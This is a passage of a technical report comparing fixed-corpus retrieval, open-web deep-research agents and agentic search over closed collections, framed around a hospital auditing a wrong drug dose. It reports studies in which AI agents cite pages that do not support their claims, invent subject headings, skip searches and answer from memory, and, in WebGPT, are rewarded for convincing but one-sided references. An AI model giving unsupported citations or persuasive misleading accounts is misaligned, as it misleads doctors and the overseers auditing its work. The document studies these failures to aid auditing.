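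Verberne and colleagues describe an experiment in which ChatGPT was most useful when time was short and precision mattered more than recall. For a hospital that must not miss an exception for dialysis patients, recall matters more than precision. ChatGPT also sometimes invented subject headings that don't exist in MeSH, the standard vocabulary for indexing medical literature. In *ReviewPilot*'s form of query, an invented heading does no harm as an extra alternative. If it replaces the real heading, the search can miss studies, and if it is the only term in its bracket, the search returns nothing. A program can check every heading against the official list before a fixed query runs.

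Boolean queries also return far more records than a model usually gets to read. *A Large-Scale, Cross-Disciplinary Corpus of Systematic Reviews* (2026) includes a trial run of 12,005 queries, reconstructed in simplified form from published reviews. Precision was 1.4%, meaning that the review cited about one in 70 of the records its query returned. The original queries may have done better. Human reviewers cope with the volume by screening titles and abstracts.

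The hospital's system could rank the matches and keep the top few, or have a model screen them. Screening gives the model some choice again, but only within a fixed list, and the system can record each decision. An officer who asks why the answer left out the dialysis page would then find that either the query didn't match it or the model rejected it.

The boundary holds only if the model that answers the question starts afresh. If it keeps the passages it read while drafting, they belong to E as well. The hospital would also have to review its queries with each release, since new drugs and terms appear. Verberne and colleagues cite an estimate that 23% of systematic reviews need updating within two years.

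This arrangement suits questions that come up often, such as how to adjust a common anticoagulant for kidney disease, because a pharmacist can check the queries before anyone uses them. For an unusual question, the agent would have to draft the queries with no time for a pharmacist to check them. If one search depends on the result of another, as in the question about Yeshahework Yilma's mother, the agent would have to explore before it could write the final queries, and the officer would again need a trace of that exploration. The hospital could use prepared queries for routine dosing questions, send the rest to a logged agent, and label each answer so that the doctor knows which search produced it.

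## The case for searching the open web

The opposite view is that the hospital shouldn't restrict the agent to a fixed collection. Nobody can assemble a collection that covers every question, so the hospital may lose more in missing answers than it gains in certainty. On this view, the agent should search the web, and the operator should audit each answer through its sources. If every claim links to a page and the operator keeps a copy of that page, the safety officer can check the answer even though nobody approved the page in advance.

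No company argues for searching the open web quite so bluntly. OpenAI and Google come closest, since their research agents search the web by default, though the agents can also search private files. The two companies give their reasons for starting from the web in a research paper and several product pages.

### WebGPT

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. Earlier work, such as that of Lewis and colleagues, had focused on improving the retriever. Nakano and colleagues instead sent the model's queries to Microsoft's Bing, because modern search engines were already powerful and indexed many up-to-date documents. They could then concentrate on teaching the model to use a search engine, which people do well and can demonstrate.

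At each step, the model received a written summary of where it was, including the question and the text of the current page. It replied with one command, such as search, click a link, find a phrase in the page, scroll, go back, quote or stop. The model kept no other memory of earlier steps. When it used the quote command, which matters most for an audit, the program stored the page's title, domain name and the quoted extract. Once browsing ended, the model wrote its answer from only the question and the stored extracts.

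An officer investigating such an answer would have all the text the model had in front of it when it wrote. The exposed set E is larger, though, because it includes pages the model read but didn't quote. Those pages influenced where it searched next and which extracts it chose.

Nakano and colleagues collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser and about 21,500 comparisons between two answers. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Human judges preferred the best model's answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

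The references were mainly meant to help the judges. Deciding whether a technical claim is true can take an expert, while deciding whether a passage supports it is much easier, and different judges agree more often. Today's case for auditing by citation rests on the same reasoning. Nakano and colleagues also warned that their training rewarded references that judges found convincing, even if these gave an unfair picture of the evidence. They added that citations make an answer look more authoritative, so people may rely on it too much.

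### How a deep-research run works

The commercial products do much the same thing at greater length. If the hospital doctor put the anticoagulant question to one of them, the run would go roughly like this:

1. The agent breaks the question into parts and drafts a plan. In ChatGPT, according to OpenAI, a separate model first asks the user to clarify the request and then rewrites it in more detail, so the research model doesn't start from the doctor's own words. In Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent*, developers can ask to approve the plan first, but this option is off by default.
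2. The agent writes a query and gets back a list of results. Google estimates about 80 searches for a typical task and up to 160 for the more thorough version, Deep Research Max.
3. It opens some of the results and reads them, or looks for a phrase such as "creatinine clearance" within a long page.
4. It follows links to pages that the search didn't return, such as the trial behind a guideline.
5. It revises its approach. If the guideline turns out to be an old edition, the agent searches for the current one.
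6. It writes a report and attaches citations to its claims.

OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) includes a partial record of its agent working on a benchmark question. The agent had to find the nano-compound in the article that didn't mention plasmons, from the 2012 conference proceedings of the journal *Scientific Reports*. It searched for the journal and year, hit a page that wouldn't load, and looked for a cached copy. It then worked out that the proceedings came from a materials-research meeting held that spring, found a page that seemed to list four articles, and began ruling out those about plasmons. OpenAI hid the rest to keep the answer secret. The published record summarises the agent's reasoning and marks each search and page visit, but it mostly omits the queries and page addresses.

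Search results usually show a few lines from each page, and those lines enter the model's input even if the model never opens the page. The citations in the finished report therefore cover only part of E.

### What the web adds

One argument for searching the open web is its coverage. OpenAI describes deep research as especially good at finding niche information that a person would have to piece together from many websites. *How Deep Research Works* (Sridhar and Selvan, 2025), a talk by two members of Google DeepMind, uses the example of how to win an athletic scholarship for shot put, a question few curators would have in mind when building a collection. An agent answering it has to plan around missing evidence and combine sources.

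The *Scientific Reports* question is a less clear case. An archive of that journal would have been enough to answer it, and an agent could have searched the archive as freely as the web, but somebody would have had to know beforehand which archive to load.

Searching the open web can turn up newer information. The regulator's August warning about the anticoagulant is on the web but not in the June release. The hospital could publish an emergency release within a day, but only if someone there noticed the warning. A web agent can find the warning even if no one at the hospital has noticed it, provided the search engine has indexed the new page and ranked it above older advice.

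**Independence from the curator.** Product documents emphasize this argument less, but it follows from the other two. Suppose the hospital's committee copied a dose incorrectly or left out a study unfavorable to its preferred drug. An agent confined to the June release may find nothing that contradicts the committee, however many searches it runs. On the web, it can compare the hospital's figure with the regulator's.

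But web search is curated too. Nakano and colleagues attributed part of WebGPT's truthfulness to Bing's filtering and part to their instruction that judges should favour trustworthy sources, though they didn't expect everyone to agree with their ratings of trustworthiness. The hospital can ask its own committee why it left out a study, but has no similar way to find out why a search engine ranked a page 40th.

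The wording of the question also affects what the search finds. WebGPT usually accepted the assumptions in a question. If a doctor asked why the full dose is safe in kidney disease, the web is large enough to contain some pages that call it safe, and the answer might be based on those.

### Auditing by citation

An operator who replaces the fixed collection with the open web needs links for individual claims, stored copies of the pages, and some check on source quality.

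Current products provide links to their sources. OpenAI says its agent can cite specific sentences or passages, and Google promises detailed sourcing for claims in *Build with Gemini Deep Research*. OpenAI also calls the output "traceable", but a claim is traceable only if the linked page supports it.

Stored copies are harder to obtain. Developers who use OpenAI's API with storage switched on get 30 days of logs, which list only page visits, so an officer who opens an investigation in the third month has to rely on logs the hospital kept itself. In ChatGPT, deleting a conversation also deletes its research reports, subject to the workspace's retention rules. WebGPT kept the text it quoted, but an extract can stop just before the sentence that exempts dialysis patients.

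A hospital could solve this by routing all browsing through its own tool. OpenAI's research models can work with an outside server that offers one function for searching and another for fetching documents. If the hospital ran such a server, gave it access to the web and switched off the built-in web search, the server could save every result list and every page before passing them on. Call everything saved during one run S. Then

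E ⊆ S

just as E ⊆ C_v holds for a closed release, and the officer can search S for a wrong dose in the same way. She gets this list only after the run, however, so she can't look for errors in it beforehand, and the next question will produce a different S.

Quality checks are mostly instructions to the model. In its sample prompt, OpenAI tells the agent to prefer official websites to blogs that chase search rankings, and original papers to summaries of them. The model still has to recognise which is which, and at launch OpenAI admitted that deep research could struggle to tell authoritative information from rumour. WebGPT had the same weakness, and Nakano and colleagues note that it sometimes quoted highly unreliable sites. In an example they chose to show a failure, the model was asked whether dreaming of doing something and making a wish brings success, and it answered that the power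 of thought can make wishes come true.

### How often citations support their claims

A good citation can fail to exist as well as fail to hold. *DeepTRACE* (2025), a method for auditing these systems, measures both problems. Let C_ij be 1 if statement i cites source j and 0 otherwise, and let F_ij be 1 if source j really supports statement i. Then

accuracy = Σ C_ij·F_ij / Σ C_ij

thoroughness = Σ C_ij·F_ij / Σ F_ij

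In its worked example, an answer has seven citations, four of which support their statements, so accuracy is 4/7. The sources support the statements in ten places, and the answer cites four of them, so thoroughness is 4/10. Both measures consider only the sources already retrieved, so neither would show that the agent had missed the August warning.

For accuracy, there is a large measurement from 2026. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, built a research agent with web search and ran it with 14 different language models. They drew 130 questions from two existing benchmarks. A program with no language model in it split each report into sentences and matched them to their links. The team then tested whether each link opened, whether the page was on the claim's topic, and whether it supported the claim's facts, numbers and dates. A language model judged topic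 and support, and people reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgments to calibrate it. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

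At GPT-5.2's rate, a report with 40 cited claims would have about 16 that the cited pages don't support. A doctor who clicked a few links would find working pages about the right drug and might well check no further.

Support for cited claims got worse as the agent searched more. When Onweller and colleagues capped GPT-5.4 at two tool calls, 78.6% of its cited claims passed, compared with 45.9% at ten calls and 16.7% at 150. Claude Opus 4.6 fell less, from 80.0% at two calls to 57.9% at 150. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources.

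Companies report that more searching gives better results. A chart in OpenAI's launch post shows the pass rate on expert tasks rising with the number of tool calls allowed, and The Decoder's *Google launches Deep Research and Deep Research Max agents* relays Google's statement that the Max version draws on more sources and catches nuances that its predecessor missed. But an agent may reach better conclusions after 100 searches and still attach the wrong page to many of its sentences, which would make its best reports the hardest to audit.

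The percentages need some caution:

- Onweller and colleagues tested their own agent, so the figures don't describe ChatGPT's or Google's products, and both companies have newer models by now.
- When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to every uncited sentence before it. Some failures may therefore be sentences that the citation was never meant to cover.
- The judge also passed claims that were merely consistent with the page, which pushes the figures up.
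- Every success rate (the share of questions that produced a cited report) is a multiple of 1/30, and several of them are impossible with 130 questions. Each model may have answered only about 30.

The judge failed a claim if the page contradicted it or didn't mention it, so a failed claim could still be true. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, gives separate verdicts on whether the cited source supports a claim and whether all the available evidence does. Under its rules, a second source can't make up for a bad citation, and a page that fails to load doesn't count as a contradiction. The officer needs both verdicts because a correct dose with the wrong link may have come from the model's memory.

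Newer models still misdescribe what they cite, at least on one narrow task. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) tested whether six systems could tell if earlier papers had already studied a research question. The systems received a set of papers and made 38 claims that one of the papers came close to the question. Independent checks rejected 26. The sample is small, with an uncertainty range of 38% to 100%. When the systems checked their own claims, they threw out 21 of the 26 wrong ones and kept 9 of the 12 right ones, so a second pass is worth running.

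Since the researchers had supplied the papers, poor searching can't explain those errors. A hospital would face the same problem inside the June release. Onweller and colleagues didn't test agents on private collections, so we can't tell from their results whether the problem would be smaller there.

### What the officer still can't find out

With complete logs and saved pages, the officer can see what the agent searched for and which results it read or skipped, and she can compare each claim with the page as it was at the time.

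She can't establish which pages the agent could have read. Suppose it missed the August warning. If the page with the warning appears in a saved list of results, the agent passed over it. If it doesn't, the search engine may not have indexed the page yet, may have ranked it too low, or may have found no match for the agent's wording. Repeating the query won't show which of these happened, because the index has probably changed since, and she can't recalculate a commercial search engine's ranking as she could BM25's.

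### The same agent over private files

Google's agent, like OpenAI's, can search beyond the web. Google Cloud's *Gemini Deep Research Agent* describes a single agent that works over the public web and private company data. In February 2026, OpenAI added the option to restrict web searches to trusted sites, according to an update to *Eine Einführung in Deep Research* (2025), the German version of its launch post. Users can also have the agent favour the listed sites but still let it search the rest of the web.

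The hospital could use this to combine the June release with the regulator's website. Its agent could then find the August warning but would never see a forum post. The officer would know which organisations' pages the agent could have read, though she would still need saved copies to know which versions. With this setup, patient details could leak into web queries. For sensitive data, OpenAI suggests doing the web research first, then searching the private files in a second run with no web access.

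An operator who wants web search switched off should test that it is. Google lets developers list the tools its agent may use, and web search is on if they list none. But leaving it off the list may not disable it, because one example in Google's documentation lists only file search and asks the agent to compare a company's annual report with current news from the public web.

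## What a model gains by choosing its own queries over a fixed corpus

A web agent differs from classic RAG both in who writes the queries and in what the queries can reach, so comparing the two doesn't reveal which difference mattered. Several research teams have therefore kept the collection fixed and varied only the searcher and its tools. The agent in such an experiment works under the same conditions the hospital would impose with its June release.

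### 830 questions over 100,195 documents

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) adapts BrowseComp, a test for web agents. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions built from indirect clues, such as several characteristics of an unnamed person. The questions are hard for both people and models, but each has a short answer that is easy to check.

BrowseComp supplies no source documents, so Chen and colleagues had to find them. They gave each question and its answer to o3, an OpenAI model with web search, and asked it for pages supporting every clue. They dropped 124 questions for which o3 returned nothing usable and another 137 because they couldn't download every page it cited. Fourteen students then checked the remaining 1,005, marking the text that supported each clue and searching for at least 20 more minutes when evidence was missing. This took more than 400 hours and left 830 questions.

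The team also added pages that look relevant but don't help. GPT-4o broke each question into about seven simpler ones, and the team collected up to 100 Google results for each. The finished collection has 100,195 documents, averaging about 5,200 words. A typical question has six documents with evidence for answering it.

The agent's only tool takes a query and returns the first 512 tokens (word pieces) of five documents. This leaves out most of a long document, but for 86.5% of the questions, at least one document contains the answer within those first 512 tokens. Chen and colleagues paired each model with BM25 and with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a neural retriever that compares meanings.

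| Model | Correct with BM25 | Searches | Correct with Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 23.2 | 70.1% | 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 25.9 | 63.5% | 24.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B (high effort) | 28.7% | 19.5 | 42.9% | 18.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 11.2 | 36.1% | 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 10.4 | 35.4% | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 0.9 | 10.4% | 0.9 |

The better retriever helped every model, and most of them needed slightly fewer searches to do better.

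These scores are from August 2025, and newer models do much better. With the neural retriever, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 36.8% of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 69.0% with the same retriever in *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (May 2026).

Chen and colleagues compared GPT-5 writing its own queries with a single search that used the full question as the query, as classic RAG does. With BM25, the top 100 results of the single search contained 4.7% of the evidence documents. GPT-5 made about 23 searches and saw at most about 116 results per question, which included 61.7% of the evidence. With the neural retriever, the single search found 47.7% and GPT-5 found 79.0%. In both cases GPT-5 saw about as many results as the single search returned, so nearly all the gain came from better queries rather than from reading more results.

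But this comparison favors the agent. BrowseComp's questions avoid naming what they ask about, so their own words make poor queries. A single search has a much better chance with the doctor's question, which names the anticoagulant and the kidney disease.

Chen and colleagues also measured how much of the difficulty comes from searching. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions when given all the evidence documents, but 35.4% when it had to find them with the neural retriever. Qwen3-32B answered 83.3% with the evidence supplied and only 10.4% when it had to search. It averaged less than one search per question, although the prompt told it to use the tool, so it could gain little from choosing its own queries. OpenAI's smaller open model, gpt-oss-20B, answered 13.4% at its lowest effort level, with about two searches, and 34.6% at its highest, with about 24.

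### Searching the files directly

The command-line agent in *Beyond Semantic Similarity* has no retriever and works on the 100,195 documents as plain files. It can print every line that contains a phrase and pass those lines to a second command that filters them. In the hospital, it could list every file that mentions "creatinine clearance", keep the ones that also mention dialysis, and print the text around each match.

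The researchers built their stronger version on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. They switched off web search and page fetching, and blocked the folder that held the benchmark's data so that the agent couldn't look up the answers. Over all 830 questions, accuracy rose from 69.0% with the neural retriever to 80.0% with the command line. The total cost fell from \$1,440 to \$1,016, or from about \$1.73 to \$1.22 per question.

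One might expect that the command-line agent won by finding documents the retriever missed. Mostly it didn't. It got 176 questions right that the retriever agent got wrong, and the reverse happened 76 times. The researchers checked which of the benchmark's key documents the retriever agent had seen on those 176 questions:

- In 34 cases it had seen none of them.
- In 83 cases it had seen some, but not enough to get to the next step.
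- In 59 cases it had seen all of them and still answered wrongly.

In 142 of the 176 cases, the retriever agent found at least one useful document. The command-line agent made more use of such documents by checking exact phrases, reading the lines around a match and using names it found there in its next search. Whole-file reads made up only 9.1% of its shell commands.

Some of this gain may come from reading past the first 512 tokens of a document. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a tool for opening whole documents and kept the ordinary retriever, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%.

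The researchers tested the same idea with a smaller model, GPT-5.4 nano, on 100 of the questions. They scored how far the agent narrowed a document down. If the document has b segments of fixed length and the shortest passage the agent extracted covers a of them, the score is

1 − log a / log b

On a scale of 0 to 100, a score of 0 means the agent only ever had the whole document in view, and a score near 100 means it isolated a small passage. The command-line agent averaged 48.4 and the retriever agent 21.7. For a document of 64 segments, those scores correspond to passages of about 9 and 26 segments.

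The command-line agent answered 73 of the 100 questions correctly and the retriever agent 45. But the command-line agent saw only 28.0% of the key documents on average, compared with 56.7% for the retriever agent. Someone checking the command-line agent's trace would find precise passages, but often fewer of the documents that support the answer. It saw no key document for 30 questions, so at least three of its correct answers must have come from another document, the model's memory or a guess.

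With this model, using the command line raised the number of tool calls from 18 to 35 and the cost per question from 5 cents to 10. An agent that could only read files and search for text in them answered 61% of questions correctly at under 4 cents each. The hospital might prefer that version anyway, because two narrow tools are easier to confine than a full command line.

The main weakness is handling large collections. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was run again on 100 questions after unrelated web documents were added to the collection. At 200,000 documents, the agent made 86.9 tool calls per question instead of 38.5, its cost more than doubled, and its accuracy fell by 13.6 points. At 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5%, and the agent ran out of tool calls on 20 questions. A text search over a larger collection returns more matches for the agent to sift through, and the agent may never reach a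 useful document.

An index handles growth better. When Chen and colleagues enlarged their collection to 9.8 million documents, the share of evidence in the neural retriever's top 100 results fell from 47.7% to 37.6%. They call the new collection ten times the size of the original, but by their own counts it is about 98 times. They tried only two weak agents on it, and those searched once or twice per question, so the test doesn't show how GPT-5 would have performed.

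Collection size isn't the whole explanation, because the command-line agent also averaged 83.0% on six sets of questions over 21 million short Wikipedia passages. Those questions are probably easier to answer with text search, since many of them name a person or a place. The paper also reports a 30.7-point lead over the best rival there, but the rivals used models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, so the margin is weak evidence about the tools. The June release has thousands of passages, well within the range where direct search worked.

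### Agents against a well-built pipeline

Classic RAG is a weak baseline. An operator can add components that repair its known faults and still keep the queries fixed. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent with a pipeline improved in this way.

The pipeline runs the same steps for every question. A router compares the question with examples of on-topic and off-topic questions to decide whether to search. GPT-4o then writes a short passage that answers the question, and the system searches with that passage because it resembles the stored documents more than a question does. Finally, a re-ranker model scores the 20 best results against the query and reorders them. The agent instead has a single search tool and decides whether to use it, how to word the query and whether to search again.

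The collections were a set of financial texts, an English grammar forum, and two large copies of Wikipedia, one for general questions and one for checking factual claims. Higher is better in every row:

| Comparison | Fixed pipeline | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to search: finance | 95.7 | 98.8 |
| Deciding whether to search: grammar forum | 96.6 | 99.8 |
| Deciding whether to search: factual claims | 87.9 | 64.6 |
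| Ranking of results after rewording the query, average of four collections | 52.8 | 55.6 |
| Ranking of results after re-ranking or repeated search, average of two collections | 49.5 | 43.9 |
| Answers to finance questions judged correct, largest model | 95.5 | 91.8 |

The first three rows give F1, which combines precision P (the share of the system's searches that were warranted) with recall R (the share of on-topic questions for which it searched):

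F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

On factual claims, the agent's recall was only 49.3%, meaning it skipped about half of the searches it should have made. Ferrazzi and colleagues blame unnecessary searches, but an F1 of 64.6 with that recall requires a precision of about 94%, so nearly all the searches it did make were warranted. When it skipped a search, it presumably answered from parametric memory. This is the worst kind of failure for the hospital, because a closed collection gives no protection when the agent doesn't search it. A fixed pipeline that always searches can't fail in this way.

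The ranking scores measure how near the top of the list the relevant documents appear. The agent's lead over the pipeline was widest on general questions, at 51.7 to 43.9. Rewording the query helped most on factual claims, where a plain search with the user's own words scored 66.2, the pipeline 81.1 and the agent 83.1. On finance and grammar, the plain search beat both.

The pipeline's clearest advantage came from re-ranking. The agent could have searched again to improve poor results, but it did so for only 10% of questions, and on average 53% of the documents were the same as before. The instructions probably contributed, since they told the agent not to repeat actions unnecessarily and to answer once it saw relevant documents. It never took more than three turns. The models that did well on BrowseComp-Plus made 20 or more searches, so Ferrazzi and colleagues tested an agent that searched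 relatively little.

They also tested both systems with four sizes of Qwen3. As the model grew, both systems improved at about the same rate. On the finance questions, a model acting as judge passed more of the agent's answers than the pipeline's with the smallest Qwen3, but more of the pipeline's with the other three.

The agent used 2.7 times as many input tokens as the pipeline on finance questions and 3.6 times as many on the grammar forum, and it took about 1.5 times as long. Ferrazzi and colleagues recommend combining the agent with the pipeline and suggest giving the agent a re-ranker. The agent would still be confined to the collection, because a re-ranker only reorders passages that are already in it.

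*AgenticRAG* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) gives its agent more freedom and harder material. It runs on top of a company's existing search service and keeps that service's access controls. Over at most 15 rounds, the model can search with up to five phrasings at once, look for a phrase inside one document, open a document at a chosen line, and summarise its findings when its working memory fills up.

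Suresh and colleagues measured how often the top-ranked document was a right one on BRIGHT, a set of questions from online forums whose answers depend on long web pages. A single search scored 8.4%, and an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 over the same search service scored 49.6%, which they describe as a 5.9-fold improvement. But their search service is built for speed and scale, and on a single search it does worse than plain BM25, which scored 11.4%. The agent's score is less than double that of the best neural retriever they tried, which scored 27.8%.

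The results on company filings are harder to discount. FinanceBench has 150 questions about 84 filings, which average about 140 pages. Traditional RAG answered 24.2% correctly, and the agent with GPT-5 mini answered 92.0%. Given the right pages, the same model answered 94.0%, so having to find them lowered accuracy by only two points. As in the hospital's guidelines, the deciding detail in a filing is often in a table deep inside a long document.

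The agent was also more expensive to run, using 2.6 times as many tokens as a single search on BRIGHT and 7.8 times as many on FinanceBench. It was also weak on questions with many relevant documents. In the BRIGHT subset with about seven per question, even the better of the two models scored only 7.1%, partly because the measure counts only the top document, which keeps scores low when seven are relevant. Suresh and colleagues add that their agent tends to explore a few documents in depth when it should search more widely. This would be a problem for a doctor who wants every guideline that mentions a drug.

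After trials inside the company, Suresh and colleagues added a switch that sends simple questions to a fixed, traditional RAG pipeline and complex ones to the agent, which chooses its own queries. Simple questions then get faster answers, and they report good early signs but no measurements. They contrast their switch with Adaptive-RAG, a 2024 method that chooses a retrieval strategy by how complex the question looks. In their view, Adaptive-RAG mostly keeps the old arrangement, in which the system decides what to retrieve before the model does any serious reasoning.

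For the hospital, the fixed pipeline is the better choice when one search with the doctor's words, plus a re-ranker, finds the right page. It is cheaper and faster, and staff can test it in advance. The agent is worth the extra expense and time when the answer depends on a second fact that must first be found by searching, or when the answer lies deep inside a long document.

### The queries that agents write

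Search agents don't write queries the way people ask questions, and this affects which retriever suits them. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SAGE* with 1,200 questions over about 200,000 scientific papers, split across four fields. Half of the questions have one paper as the answer, and a typical one describes that paper by a range of years, a conference, the number of references, a detail from a figure and the references it shares with another paper.

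Hu and colleagues ran DR Tulu, an open-source research agent, with three retrievers. When each search returned five papers, the agent identified the right paper 75.8% of the time with BM25, and 46.9% and 38.7% of the time with two neural retrievers. Returning ten papers per search raised accuracy for all three, but BM25 stayed ahead at 81.2%. On the other half of the questions, which ask for background reading on a research topic, BM25 and the better neural retriever were about level.

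This reverses the result of Chen and colleagues, who found the neural retriever far ahead for every model. Hu and colleagues attribute the reversal to the queries. DR Tulu tends to write strings of keywords, which BM25 matches directly, whereas neural retrievers are trained on ordinary sentences.

The mismatch can get worse as the agent keeps searching. One question asked for a paper that uses physics-informed heuristics. The neural retriever returned papers with "physics-informed" in the title, the agent then used that phrase even more in its next queries, and the search drifted away from the target. BM25 stayed closer to the target because it kept matching the other words. It also found more new papers, about three per search compared with two for the weaker neural retriever.

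The queries may not be the only cause. SAGE's questions are full of exact details such as conference names and years, which suit word matching. Each paper also had to fit into a single vector, which loses detail when the document is long. Hu and colleagues tested only one agent in depth, and they note that GPT-5 and Gemini write more structured queries. Their test also didn't include the neural retriever that did best on BrowseComp-Plus. An operator therefore can't pick a retriever from published rankings alone. The hospital could log its own agent's queries for a week, run them through two retrievers over the June release, and see which returns the right pages.

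Hu and colleagues also changed the documents to suit the agent. A language model read each paper and wrote eight keywords, which the team put at the top of the paper with its authors, year and conference. BM25's score rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, while the neural retrievers gained less than two points. Like the rewritten keys of Lee and colleagues, this makes a closed collection easier to search without adding documents, but here the added words become part of the indexed text. The hospital would have to keep them in a separate field so that doctors don't mistake a model's keywords for part of a guideline.

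### Telling the agent what the collection holds

An agent that doesn't know what a collection contains has to guess whether to search it and what words to use in the query. Ferrazzi and colleagues' experiment provides some evidence of this. The agent on the grammar forum was told to search only for posts about English grammar, and it decided correctly whether to search almost every time. For factual claims, the instructions described only "a knowledge base of factual information", which could cover almost any claim, and the agent skipped half the searches it should have made. The two tasks differ in other ways too, so the wording of the instructions may not be the only cause.

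Suresh and colleagues similarly found in their trials that the model could tell similar passages apart and repeated fewer searches when results included each document's title, file name and type. A catalogue gives the agent this information before its first query. For the hospital, it might list the chapters of the June release with their dates, every drug's generic and brand names, and the patient groups with separate rules. An agent that sees a dialysis chapter in the list can search it even if the doctor never mentioned dialysis. It would also search for the generic name when the doctor types the brand name, which avoids the failure that a fixed query repeats for everyone.

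A catalogue also helps an agent make better use of a limited number of searches. In the enlarged collections of *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, finding the first useful document took most of the effort. An agent that first chooses a branch of a topic tree like the one in *FieldGuide* starts with a smaller collection, but if it chooses the wrong branch, it misses everything in the others.

The catalogue is text that reaches the model, so it belongs to the exposed set and needs the same care as the documents. If a program builds it from the titles and headings of the June release, containment still holds. If a language model summarises each chapter for it, the agent should use the summaries only to find pages, as it should with a graph index's summaries. An agent working from May's catalogue won't look for a chapter that the committee added in June, so the hospital should rebuild the catalogue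 with each release and store the two together.

### Collections built around their questions

These experiments show that a model can gain a great deal from choosing its own queries, even without access to the open web. How much the hospital would gain is less certain, because the researchers built most of their collections around the questions.

Chen and colleagues kept a BrowseComp question only if they had the evidence for it, which removed 436 of the 1,266. GPT-4.1 failed on 6.5% of the remaining questions even when given all the evidence, and annotators confirmed that the documents contained the answers. FinanceBench's 84 filings are the ones its questions are about, and BRIGHT's pages include those that people cited in the best forum answers. These collections contain the evidence, so an agent is always right to keep searching them.

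SAGE shows this effect. Hu and colleagues ran the same agent, DR Tulu, on the web and on their closed collection. It identified the right paper 42.0% of the time with web search and 75.8% with BM25 over the closed collection, which is higher than GPT-5's 71.7% on the web. But Hu and colleagues built each field's collection by starting with the target papers and their references, then adding others up to a limit of 50,000. The right paper was therefore always in the collection, and the agent had far fewer wrong ones to sort through. The retriever still mattered, since the weakest one reached only 38.7% on the same closed collection, below the web result.

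The hospital's committee writes its guidelines without knowing what doctors will ask, so some questions will have no answer in the June release. The gains in these experiments apply to questions whose answers are in the release.

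## Whether a search can be reconstructed and rerun

The agents that did well in those experiments made 20 or more searches per question, and each search gave the model several passages. After a wrong dose, the hospital's safety officer has to find out which passages the model received. An agent writes its queries as it goes, so she depends on what the system recorded.

### Reading, replaying and running again

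People use "reproducible" for three different activities:

| What the officer does | What she needs | What she learns |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the trace | A complete record of the run | What the agent searched for and which passages reached it, if the record is accurate |
| Replays the logged queries | The trace, plus the same release, index and retriever | Whether those queries really return those passages |
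| Runs the agent afresh, many times | The same model, instructions and settings as well | How often the system makes the same mistake |

To replay the search, a program runs each logged query q_i against the June release and compares the results with the logged R_i, without using the language model. If they match for every i, the officer has confirmed the retrieval record.

She can't learn from a fresh run what happened in the old one. Suppose the agent missed the dialysis page on Tuesday and finds it when she asks the same question on Friday. Tuesday's dose was still wrong, and she can find where the search failed only in Tuesday's trace. But if the agent misses the page in eight of 20 fresh runs, she knows the hospital should stop using the agent for such questions.

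A system can pass one of these checks and fail another, so an audit should report each result separately. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) proposes giving each action by a tool-using agent a "receipt" with separate fields for the integrity of the evidence, the result of a replay, and a judgment of whether the evidence supports the claim.

### What the trace has to record

| Record | What goes wrong without it |
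|---|---|
| Hashes of the release and the index | Nobody can tell whether a replay searches the same text |
| Retriever version and settings, such as the number of results and the rule for ties | The same query can return other passages |
| Model version, instructions and sampling settings | A fresh run tests a different system |
| Every query and its results, in order | There is nothing to replay, or nothing to compare the replay with |
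| The exact text that went to the model | A list of results can overstate what the model saw |
| What later left the context (the text in the model's input at a given moment) | The officer can't tell whether a page was still in view when the model wrote the answer |

The last two rows are easy to get wrong. For example, the search tool that Chen and colleagues gave their agents returned only the first 512 tokens of each document, so someone reading a log of document names would think the model had read far more than it had.

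A log can also omit some of what the model saw. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, the researchers asked a native speaker to judge a sample of documents that was meant to exclude any the agent had already inspected. They compiled the list of inspected documents from logs that had cut off long tool outputs, so the sample included a document that a tool had shown to the agent. The error didn't affect their figures, because the speaker never labelled that document. An officer working from such a log could conclude that the agent never saw a page that was in its input.

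Long runs also drop text. *QRAE* (2026) describes a method for compressing a search agent's context. On BrowseComp-Plus, the method cut average use from 177,000 tokens per question to 55,000, and the agent answered slightly more questions correctly. With a method like this, the agent could find the dialysis page in its third search but no longer have the page's wording in its context when it writes the answer. The page belongs to E whether or not its wording is still in context, but the officer would draw a different lesson from the error in each case.

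Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence*, describe a design that covers much of the table. Their system, BLAZE, helps researchers work from a knowledge base of 158,338 papers. Its programs can't read the database directly. They send a request to a retrieval service, and the reply doubles as an "evidence snapshot" that contains:

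- the query, and the rewritten query if the system changed it
- identifiers of the papers, passages, tables and figures that it returned
- their scores, the search method and details of the source

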